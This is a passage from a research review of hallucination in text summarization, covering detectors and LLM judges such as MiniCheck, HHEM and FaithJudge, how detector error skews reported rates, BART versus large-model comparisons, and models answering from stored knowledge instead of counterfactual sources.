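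*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) needed even less data because the data was designed around the cases that earlier detectors got wrong. GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For "the fire broke out on Monday", it might write that the fire broke out the day after the marathon and that the marathon took place on Sunday. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and further documents that each leave out one sentence and usually don't support the claim. A second procedure deleted sentences from real documents.

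The largest of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them made in this way. On ten test sets it averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 test items cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Tang and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every dataset. This is a fairer test than choosing a threshold for each one, because people checking their own documents usually have no labelled examples to choose it with. With the fixed threshold, SummaC-Conv scored 62.1%, below the simpler version of SummaC.

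The company Vectara built a detector, HHEM, and has used it since 2023 to rank language models on a public leaderboard. Each model summarizes a fixed set of mostly short passages, and its hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags. The open version, with 110 million parameters, is small enough to run on thousands of summaries whenever a new model appears.

### Language models as judges

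A large language model can also do the checking. The user gives it the source, the output and an instruction to decide whether the source supports every claim. Some prompts ask for reasoning before the verdict, and others supply a list of claims to check one by one. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared such judges with trained detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. These are some of their balanced accuracies for checking a whole summary at once:

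| Detector | BART and its relatives | News, 2023 language models | Meetings, 2023 language models | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (later, larger version) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason first | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, with a prompt from Jacovi and colleagues | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

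The detectors AlignScore and HHEM were much less accurate on summaries from large language models than on those from BART-style models. A comparison of BART with GPT-4 using either detector therefore partly measures how accurate the detector is on each model's summaries.

Scores also depend on the procedure. GPT-4o's average over the four sets ranged from 73.0% to 77.4% depending on the prompt. Splitting news summaries into single claims before checking them raised AlignScore from 53% to 68% but lowered MiniCheck from 79% to 73%. Tang and colleagues had found little benefit from splitting, which raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points at about twice the cost.

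A model acting as judge might favour its own writing, so Jacovi and colleagues' leaderboard averages the verdicts of three models from different companies. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of this bias in a small check with three judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second to o3-mini, and o3-mini ranked Gemini first.

### FaithBench and FaithJudge

The values in the last column of the table are much lower because Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to be hard. They ran five detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, on summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, 660 summaries remained.

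Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the unsupported spans as unwanted, benign (acceptable to a reader) or questionable (disputed). In the first round, they worked independently, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it rose to 0.75 (1 is perfect) when only clearly consistent and clearly unwanted cases were counted, and was 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category.

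No detector did well against these labels. GPT-4-Turbo had the best balanced accuracy, 58%, but its F1-macro was only 44%. A version of MiniCheck had the best F1-macro, 55%. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and F1-macro averages this over the hallucinated and consistent classes.

Part of this failure follows from how Bao and colleagues chose the cases. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40% and 60%. But GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck, which were not among the five, also did badly. Borderline labels were another difficulty, because Bao and colleagues counted "questionable" summaries as hallucinated and "benign" ones as consistent. When Tamber and colleagues left out both kinds and used the majority label instead of the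 most severe one, GPT-4o's score rose from 56% to 62.5% with a similar prompt. The MiniCheck model used in both studies stayed at 55%.

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, which shows the judge the nine other summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' marked spans, the relevant source passages and the labels. With these examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%, and its F1-macro reached 82.1%. It flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. More examples mainly raised sensitivity, probably because different models tend to make errors at the same places in an article, which the annotations identify.

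This is a large improvement, but it applies only to articles that people have already annotated. FaithJudge can rank a new model on those articles, but it can't check a summary of a new document. Its ranking of ten models was closer to the human annotations than the HHEM leaderboard's. When all three kinds of hallucination counted, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotations. The HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 pairs differently, and a random ranking would average about 22.

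Much stronger models have appeared since OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, so a judge built on one of them would probably beat 84%. Even with a better model, researchers still have to decide what counts as support. In a 2026 study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's verdicts changed sharply when the researchers asked about correctness instead of support. Some researchers have looked for signs of unsupported content in a model's internal states instead of its text, and others have used entailment scores as a reward in training.

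### How detector errors change a low rate

A detector with high balanced accuracy can still give a misleading hallucination rate. Let $p$ be the true rate. The reported rate is the hallucinated outputs that the detector catches plus the supported ones that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{reported} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

A detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% would have a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. In the table of detectors above, only GPT-4o did better, and only on news summaries. If a model writes 1,000 summaries and 30 contain unsupported content, this detector would catch 21 of the 30 and wrongly flag 5% of the 970 good summaries, about 48. The reported rate would therefore be nearly 7%, more than twice the true 3%, and about 70% of the flagged summaries would be fine.

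| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 4.85% | 6.95% |
| 4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 75% | 52.5% | 1.25% | 53.75% |

This detector overestimates true rates below about 14% and underestimates those above it, so a 2020 XSum summarizer would look better than it was and a good recent model would look worse. It also shrinks the differences between models. The gap between two models' reported rates is the true gap multiplied by 0.65 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), so a model at 3% and one at 4% appear 0.65 points apart. With 1,000 summaries from each, chance can easily move the gap by two points in either direction. Distinguishing a 0.65-point gap from chance would take about 12,000 summaries from each model, or somewhat fewer if both summarize the same articles.

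The formula can be inverted to estimate the true rate, but when that rate is low, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the specificity is 96% and the analyst assumes 95%, a true rate of 3% is estimated as 1.5%.

The detector's error rates probably differ between models, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that, among summarizers trained on Gigaword headlines, those that copied more from the source also scored higher on every faithfulness measure tested. This could mean that copying makes a summary more faithful, or only that the measures handle copied text more easily. Maynez and colleagues had warned that entailment scores are easy to game, since an article always entails its own first sentence.

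Suppose a detector has 97% specificity on summaries from a model that copies heavily and 95% on summaries from a model that rewords more, with 70% sensitivity on both. If 4% of the first model's summaries and 3% of the second's are inconsistent with their sources, the reported rates are 5.7% and 6.95%. The less faithful model appears better by more than a point. A lead of a point or two on an automatic leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another, unless people have also checked a sample of each model's flagged and unflagged summaries.

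## 2022 to 2024: did hallucination grow when large language models replaced BART?

She, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2023) that hallucination in these models "has increased significantly" compared with fine-tuned BART. Yet in their ratings, five of the six large models made fewer errors overall than BART. Hallucination covers several kinds of error, and they did not all change in the same direction. Automatic detectors can't settle the question, because they are often less accurate on large models' summaries than on BART's. Most of the useful evidence comes from people who compared the summaries with their sources.

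### News articles

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked readers to compare three models' summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. They chose articles from the spring of 2022, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One model was an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which received only the article and a request for a summary of one or three sentences. BRIO, the summarizer with the best published scores at the time, was fine-tuned on XSum or CNN/DailyMail. T0 was trained on many tasks with written instructions, including summarization on both datasets.

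For the BBC articles, readers voted GPT-3's summary the best 57% of the time and the worst 15% of the time. For BRIO the figures were 20% and 56%, and readers who disliked its summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information. This suggests that GPT-3 made fewer errors, but readers were choosing the summaries they preferred, not counting errors. The test also gave BRIO unfamiliar input, because the XSum articles it was trained on lack their opening sentence. When BRIO received whole articles, about 30% of its outputs were useless, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced these with another of BRIO's candidates. If that failed, they removed the article's opening sentence and ran BRIO again, which often produced false statements.

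Goyal and colleagues also ran automatic detectors on older articles. On CNN articles, an entailment-based detector called DAE gave Pegasus an average score of 0.82 and GPT-3 only 0.67, although the researchers rarely found errors when they read GPT-3's summaries themselves. On XSum, the same detector gave GPT-3 a much higher score than Pegasus, 0.64 compared with 0.36. The CNN scores alone would have suggested that hallucination had grown.

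Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, counted the sentences with hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and in human references, using 50 sources for each of five tasks. They found 43 in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the references. Most of the difference came from summaries of several news articles at once (5 against 62) and descriptions of computer code (9 against 46). They compared GPT-4 with BART and other fine-tuned models only by which summaries evaluators preferred, so the study doesn't show how often the older models hallucinated.

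*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared the faithfulness of both generations of models on 100 articles each from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. On XSum, they rated Pegasus faithful 57% of the time, BRIO 58%, and Instruct Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that Goyal and colleagues had used, 97%. They rated the human-written reference summaries, which were used to train Pegasus and BRIO, faithful 37% of the time.

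A 40-point gap is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but the models differ in so many ways that the gap alone doesn't reveal its cause. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 at several sizes, with and without instruction tuning. In some runs they put five articles and their reference summaries in the prompt as examples. These are the shares of faithful ratings:

| Model and number of parameters | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples | CNN/DailyMail, no examples | CNN/DailyMail, five examples |
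|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 77% | 75% | 29% | 97% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 80% | 69% | 76% | 99% |
| Instruct Ada, 350 million | 81% | 63% | 88% | 84% |
| Instruct Curie, 6.7 billion | 96% | 85% | 97% | 96% |
| Instruct Davinci, 175 billion | 97% | 77% | 99% | 98% |

The likely cause of Instruct Davinci's drop from 97% to 77% on XSum is that the reference summaries in its prompt contained facts from outside their articles, and the model imitated them. Only the prompt changed, so architecture, size and pretraining can't explain the drop. Having examples in the prompt doesn't explain it either, because five CNN/DailyMail examples lowered the model's score by only one point. The drop with five XSum examples was half the gap between Instruct Davinci without examples and Pegasus, which was trained on about 200,000 examples.

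The size of the drop is less certain than its cause. The examples also showed the model how freely to reword an article, which may have led to some errors. To save space in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues used very short articles, of 50 to 150 tokens. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) noticed that references for texts under 100 words very often added information in another collection of BBC articles. The references in the five examples may therefore have been worse than typical XSum references.

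The scores also give a rough idea of how much size and instruction tuning matter. On XSum without examples, Instruct Ada did as well as an untuned GPT-3 with 500 times as many parameters. At 175 billion parameters, tuning raised the score from 80% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, and not size, is the key to summarizing from a prompt. For faithfulness this is too strong, because the tuned models improved from 81% to 96% between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. Above that, size made almost no difference. (OpenAI had not disclosed exactly how it trained the tuned models, and the researchers inferred some details from the models' names.)

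Some of the untuned models' errors came from not following the request. When GPT-3 summarized an article about a £140,000 handbag, it wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, then added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" after the summary. With five CNN/DailyMail examples, GPT-3 scored 99% for faithfulness, so it could evidently write faithful summaries before any instruction tuning.

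On CNN/DailyMail, Pegasus scored 97% and BRIO 94%, only slightly below Instruct Davinci's 99%. Most of the gap on XSum therefore probably came from XSum's references rather than a general weakness of fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues said fine-tuned models might do much better with better training data, but they did not test this.

Copying may explain some of the rest. In Goyal and colleagues' BBC test, about 16% of the words in GPT-3's summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 25% for BRIO. Zhang and colleagues compared Instruct Davinci with freelance writers they had hired. The passages the model copied were about 12 words long on average, compared with about two for the writers. The model's summaries also scored higher for faithfulness, at 98% compared with 93% for the writers' summaries.

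### The effect of fine-tuning on one model

Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested how fine-tuning on reference summaries affects hallucination. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, turn notes about a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text counted 29 hallucinations when the model had only a prompt, and 57 after the researchers fine-tuned it on instructions written by clinicians.

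Nearly all of the increase came from additions. Contradictions of the notes hardly changed, from 8 to 7, but unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11, medications from 1 to 8, and medical conditions from 8 to 15. As with XSum, the references probably included details that the writers knew but the source didn't mention. Fine-tuning also raised the average fluency rating from 4.05 to 4.53.

GPT-5, with only a prompt, produced 36 hallucinations, more than the much smaller Llama model. But these are counts, and a text that covers more has more opportunities for error. The clinicians rated GPT-5's instructions as more relevant (4.08 against 3.23), which may mean the instructions covered more. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) reports fewer hallucinations after medical experts improved the examples used for fine-tuning or prompting.

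If references were the main problem, a BART model trained on better ones should be about as faithful as a large language model. Gilhuly and Shahzad came closest to testing this directly. They ran seven summarizers, including four large language models and a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, on 6,370 BBC articles. GPT-3.5 then checked each summary with a question-answering method like QAGS, but with yes-or-no questions. A question counted as a hallucination if it had an answer in the summary but not in the article.

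BART had the lowest hallucination score, 7.1%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-3.5, 9.9% for Mistral-7B, 10.3% for Falcon-40B and 11.0% for Llama3-8B. TextRank, an algorithm that copies two sentences from the article, scored 9.6%. A copied sentence can mislead out of context, but it can hardly contain a fact that the article lacks, so most of that 9.6% must be false alarms. The differences between the models are smaller than this false-alarm rate, so they are weak evidence that hallucination grew.

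A second method split each summary into single facts and checked them against the article. GPT-3.5 came first, with 89.9% of its facts supported. BART had 87.6%, slightly less than the copied sentences. Both tests used GPT-3.5 as the judge, which may have favoured its own summaries. The study is too imprecise to rank the models, but it found no gap close to the 40 points seen on XSum. This is the expected result if XSum's references caused most of that gap.

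### Everyday conversations

Conversations are a different kind of test, because the facts are scattered over many short messages and a plan can change halfway through. She and colleagues used 150 chats from SAMSum, a dataset of messenger conversations that linguists wrote for research. Other researchers had already labelled the errors in BART-based models' summaries of the same chats. These are the shares of summaries with errors:

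| Summaries from | Any inconsistency | Invented events |
|---|---|---|
| BART-based models | 36.7% | 5.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 18.0% | 2.7% |
| ChatGPT | 16.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Human reference | 9.3% | 0.7% |

(The text of the study gives 16.8% for Flan-T5, but no whole number of summaries out of 150 produces that figure, while 18.0% is exactly 27.)

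When she and her colleagues remarked that hallucination had increased, they were referring to invented events. These appeared in an average of 7.8% of summaries from the six large models, compared with 5.3% for BART, a difference of about four summaries in 150. Alpaca and Vicuna, small open models trained on conversations with other chatbots, account for the whole increase. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Flan-T5 invented events less often than BART.

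Flan-T5 is the closest match to BART in this table, since both are encoder-decoder models trained on SAMSum. Flan-T5 made half as many errors, and a move to decoder-only models can't explain that improvement. But Flan-T5 is more than 25 times as large as BART and was trained on many more tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

Bad references explain much less here than on XSum. Only 9.3% of the SAMSum references contained errors, but BART made errors in four times as many summaries, often because it misinterpreted the conversation. In one chat, Marsha tells three friends about a trip she has planned with John, and BART's summary leaves John out of the list of people going. Later models still make such errors. In another chat, Boris answers a request to bring in the laundry by saying he'll tell Brian to do it. ChatGPT answered "Boris" when She and colleagues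 asked who would bring it in.

Different annotators labelled the BART summaries, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than those who labelled the large models' summaries, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers also rejected vague summaries from the large models, such as those that referred to the speakers as "the group", and had the models write new ones. This probably raised the large models' error rates, because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong.

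Ferracane and colleagues relied partly on the same earlier labels for BART, so their results are not fully independent. They hired two linguists to mark errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, and added DialogSum, a dataset of real spoken dialogues. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries were inconsistent with the source, a lower rate than for any fine-tuned model. Alpaca-13B did better than most fine-tuned models. It did worse than BART overall and on the SAMSum chats, but about as well or better on DialogSum.

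The two studies give very different rates for GPT-4, 11% and 23%. The additional dialogues may explain some of the difference, but the annotators' standards probably also matter. Ferracane and colleagues paid particular attention to plausible statements that nobody in the conversation makes.

### Plausible inferences

In an example from Ferracane and colleagues, Greg tells Betsy, whom he calls "honey", that he has to work late, and asks her to pick up Johnny. GPT-4's summary refers to Johnny as "their son". This is a sensible guess, particularly since the conversation later mentions kindergarten, but nobody says it, and Johnny could be Greg's son from an earlier marriage, or a nephew. Ferracane and colleagues call such an error a *circumstantial inference*, meaning that the conversation contains circumstantial but no direct evidence for the statement.

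To explain why some of these inferences are reasonable, they cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people who cooperate in a conversation say as much as is needed and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither needs to say who he is. Someone summarizing their conversation for an outsider does have a reason to explain it, and the model can supply a likely answer.

A rough calculation suggests that circumstantial inferences were more common in the large models' summaries than in BART's. They made up 38% of the large models' errors and 1% of BART's, but these shares can't be compared directly because the large models made fewer errors in total. Ferracane and colleagues found inconsistencies in just over 30% of the large models' summaries. If each inconsistent summary had one error, about 11% of all summaries would contain a circumstantial inference. For BART, 1%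 of its 36.7% error rate on the SAMSum chats is about 0.4%. Under the same assumptions, the share of summaries with other errors fell from about 36% to 19%.

More than half of the fine-tuned models' errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% of the large models' errors. BART also wrote some ungrammatical sentences, which readers can at least recognize as faulty. When BART mixed up people, it usually linked a pronoun to the wrong person. The large models more often attributed a statement to the wrong speaker in a fluent sentence.

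Readers can catch a contradiction by finding the sentence in the source that conflicts with the summary. No sentence conflicts with "their son", so a reader would have to read the whole conversation to establish that nothing supports it. Most readers would have no reason to check, because they would make the same guess themselves.

Detectors have a similar problem. Ferracane and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each summary was consistent with its dialogue. Its balanced accuracy was 73% on the fine-tuned models' summaries and 60% on the large models'. They then used a separate prompt for each kind of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference, and had ChatGPT check each suspicious phrase against the dialogue. Balanced accuracy rose to 68% on the large models' summaries, but only to 74% on the fine-tuned models'. ChatGPT apparently accepted many circumstantial inferences until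 it was prompted to look for them.

### Medical and legal texts

In *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested whether the results for news carry over to specialized texts. They gave GPT-3.5 and a smaller version of Flan-T5 the same prompt for 50 news articles, 50 medical papers and 50 legislative bills. Linguists checked the news summaries, doctors the medical ones and attorneys the legal ones. Flan-T5 made more errors overall.

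Surprisingly, news summaries had the most errors, with an average of about 13% of sentences inconsistent with the source, compared with 11% for bills and 4% for medical papers. The news summaries also added more information that wasn't in the source, while errors in the specialized fields more often involved misreading it. Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more news in training and so had more stored facts to add. To test this, they asked the models to write about each document's topic from the title alone, and the results were closest to the original for news.

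One news summary names the author of a prizewinning book on autism as "Jeffrey Silberman". The article gives only his surname, and his first name is Steve. This fits the explanation, but the article came from XSum, which had removed its opening sentence. The high rate for news may therefore partly reflect missing information in the articles.

The low rate for medical papers is also uncertain. Only about 200 papers in the dataset were short enough for the models, so the sample was not typical. The models also copied more from medical papers. The doctors' agreement on which summaries contained errors was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Automatic detectors were of little help. Scores from QAFactEval, a question-answering detector, correlated with the experts' judgments at 0.58 on news, but only 0.27 on bills and 0.09 on medical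 papers. The researchers had not fine-tuned either model for these tasks, so the study doesn't show how a BART model trained on medical or legal summaries would have compared.

### What shrank and what grew

In summaries of short news articles and chats, the strongest large language models hallucinated much less than BART-style models on XSum and SAMSum, and at about the same rate on CNN/DailyMail, where the older models already did well. The claim that hallucination grew is closer to the truth for small open models like Alpaca, and for hallucinations that are plausible inferences.

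The error rate per claim can also fall while the share of summaries containing an error stays the same, because large language models often write longer texts, and errors add up over a document, as they do in clinical notes. If errors are independent, a summary with three claims and an error rate of 10% per claim has a 27% chance of containing at least one error. A summary with fifteen claims and an error rate of 2% per claim has a 26% chance.

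The range of tasks has grown too. Gilhuly and Shahzad excluded articles of more than 400 words, over 40% of their test set, because the smaller models could not read them in full. People now give language models whole books and long legal documents, and ask for more than a general summary. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-3 who was under investigation in an article about classified documents at Donald Trump's home, and its answer included the FBI and the Department of Justice. The hallucination rate on short news articles is a poor guide to how often models hallucinate on such requests.

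Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on harder material, including very long Chinese fiction, recorded academic talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. Automatic checkers found support in the source for 72% to 80% of the models' claims, depending on the model and dataset, and for 69% to 85% of the claims in human summaries. The checkers make mistakes, so the true share of unsupported claims may be well below 20%. The study included no BART-style model, and these rates can't be compared directly with those on short news articles.

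Human summaries were better supported by their sources than model summaries on four of the five datasets. The exception was popular-science articles about research papers, where human writers often added background that the paper did not contain. Pu and colleagues had found fewer hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries than in human ones on most of their tasks, but many of their human references also added information. Longer sources appear to be harder for the models. On research papers, model judges rated human summaries more faithful than model summaries by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers, and by 0.57 points for the longest third.

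A model that makes fewer errors may still leave more of them unnoticed if its errors are harder to notice. BART-based models had errors in 36.7% of chat summaries and ChatGPT in 16.0%. If readers noticed 80% of BART's faulty summaries but only half of ChatGPT's, 7.3% of BART's summaries and 8.0% of ChatGPT's would contain unnoticed errors. These detection rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured how often ordinary readers notice errors.

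The total number of unsupported statements has almost certainly increased, because far more people use large language models than ever used BART. Getting a summary from BART usually required some programming, whereas anyone can paste a document into a chatbot. If the number of summaries grew a thousandfold and the hallucination rate fell to a tenth, there would still be a hundred times as many summaries with unsupported content.

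## 2023 to 2025: why large language models depart from the text they are given

Flawed reference summaries explain much of what BART-style models added to their sources, but they explain less of what a large language model adds when it works from a prompt alone, because it was not fine-tuned to imitate the opening sentences of one broadcaster's articles. Such a model still adds facts that are not in the source, and it sometimes contradicts a source that states the answer plainly.

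### Attention to the source as the output grows

Most of the models that replaced BART are decoder-only, so the change of design is an obvious possible cause of their departures from the source. In these models, the source shares the attention weight with an output that keeps growing. In *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2023) named this the *attention degeneration problem* and tried to quantify it.

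They asked how much the result of an attention step changes when one source token changes slightly. Let $x_j$ be the vector of source token $j$, and $z_i$ the result of the attention step at output position $i$. The *sensitivity* is the norm, or size, of the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij} = \partial z_i / \partial x_j$. For a source of $N$ tokens, they derived two limits, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta^2$:

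$$\text{encoder-decoder:}\quad \|J_{ij}\| \le C\left(\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

$$\text{decoder-only:}\quad \|J_{ij}\| \le C\left(\frac{1}{N+i} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

$C$ is the same constant in both. Fu and colleagues first show that the sensitivity can't exceed a constant times the attention weight on the source token, provided the vectors and parameters are limited in size. They then assume that every position has an equal chance of receiving attention, so the expected weight is $1/N$ when attention covers only source tokens and $1/(N+i)$ when it also covers output tokens. The square root allows for weights above the average. They also considered only one attention head, although a layer runs several heads in parallel, and gave both designs the same parameters.

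Suppose the source has 1,000 tokens and the model has written another 1,000. The term that depends on length is 1/1000 for the encoder-decoder model and half that, 1/2000, for the decoder-only model. With a 5,000-token source and 100 tokens of output, the terms are 1/5000 and 1/5100, a difference of 2%. The lack of an encoder therefore has almost no effect on a short summary of a long document, but it could matter when the output is about as long as the source, as in translation, rewriting, or a long report based on a few retrieved passages. A longer source can reduce the term far more than the lack of an encoder does. Going from 1,000 source tokens to 5,000 cuts it by 80% in an encoder-decoder model, and by 78% in a decoder-only model that has written 100 tokens.

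The theorem is much weaker than these ratios suggest. At 95% confidence, the square root is about 1.22, so the theorem limits an attention weight to slightly more than 1.22, which is uninformative because attention weights never exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only at confidence levels below about 86%. Even at 50%, the square root is 0.59, hundreds of times larger than the term that differs between the designs.

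A tighter upper bound would lower the maximum sensitivity a model could have, but that wouldn't mean the model's actual sensitivity was any lower. Training also works against the assumption of equal attention. When a model is about to write the month in which Bergen's library will reopen, an attention head can put most of its weight on "March", however many other tokens there are.

Fu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than their theorem. They made slight random changes to the source vectors in small trained models. The effect on attention output shrank as the text grew in the decoder-only model but not in the encoder-decoder model. They also estimated the share of output words at each position that had no basis in the source, which stayed between 5% and 7% for every model. The decoder-only model had the highest share, but the gap was clear only after the 50th word. Adding an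 attention layer that covers only the source reduced the share, which is the most direct sign that attention was responsible.

The estimate is crude, though, because a word passes if it appears in the reference or usually occurs alongside words in the source. A summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor would probably pass. The models were also tiny (29 to 47 million parameters in the translation tests), and the researchers trained them from scratch. On XSum, the encoder-decoder model scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 (28.4 compared with 27.9) and slightly lower on ROUGE-L (24.5 compared with 25.1).

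In October 2025, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two designs at a more realistic scale in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*. They pretrained both on the same text, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and then tuned both on the same instructions. The decoder-only models were better after pretraining. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models did about as well on 13 tasks and ran faster. The researchers measured only perplexity (how well a model predicts a text), accuracy on questions, and the overlap of translations with reference translations. They did not measure faithfulness, so the best-controlled comparison of the two designs does not show which one hallucinates more.

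An experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption of equal attention. They gave the models 512 tokens of input and tracked their attention over 7,680 further tokens, far beyond the length the models had been trained on. The encoder-decoder model's cross-attention stayed on a small set of input tokens that hardly changed as the text went on. This may not help faithfulness, since a summary that moves from one fact to the next should draw on different parts of the source. However, the researchers averaged over all heads and layers, which would hide a few heads that retrieve particular words.

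### When the source contradicts stored knowledge

Earlier experiments had shown that encoder-decoder models, too, can disregard their source. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer throughout with another name, date or number. They tested T5, which has an encoder and cross-attention like BART's. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of on Germany. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany".

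They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Let $p_o$ be the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute. The *memorization ratio* is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.29. The other 30% of its answers match neither and are not counted.

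After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After fine-tuning on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers were wrong, so the conflict also caused errors other than reverting to the original answer.

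T5 gave the original answer most often for questions it had seen in training. The memorization ratio also rose on every test set as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues list the quality of the passages retrieved during training as another factor. This makes sense because a model can only produce the right answer by memorizing it when the passage doesn't contain it, much as BART had to learn facts that XSum's sources lacked.

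Some of the failures may come from the test itself. People answering from the altered passages picked the intended substitute 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered passages. Questions with altered passages nevertheless became a standard test of whether a model follows its source, often under the name NQ-Swap.

Swapping a name in a passage can make it very odd. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a sentence in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", although it was instructed to answer from the passage. A human reader would also suspect a mistake in such a passage.

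To find out whether models would follow a more convincing passage, Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question without a source and recorded its answer along with supporting background. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. In one of these passages, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has a royal palace. An NLI model checked that each passage entailed its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own background text, so that only firmly stored answers remained.

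When a coherent false passage was the only source, the models were highly receptive to it. When the prompt also contained a passage supporting the stored answer, they tended to return to that answer. The second result matters for retrieval-augmented generation, where a search often returns passages that disagree. A model would then favor the passage that matches its stored answer, which is often wrong. Without any source, GPT-4 answered 49% of the questions in one of the two datasets incorrectly, and ChatGPT 44%.

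FaithEval, a benchmark by Ming and colleagues, tests conflicts like these alongside other faults in a source. According to *aiXamine* (2025), it has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. A model should reply "unknown" or something similar when the context lacks the answer, report the conflict when documents in the context disagree, and answer from the context even when it contradicts common knowledge. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often answered from common knowledge instead in such counterfactual cases.

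A newer benchmark shows how large the effect still is. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked 39 models 791 questions, once with an accurate source and once with a counterfactual one. They instructed the models to answer only from the source. These are the shares of correct answers, where "correct" means the answer that the source gives:

| Model | Accurate source | Counterfactual source |
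|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85% | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning mode off | 88% | 47% |

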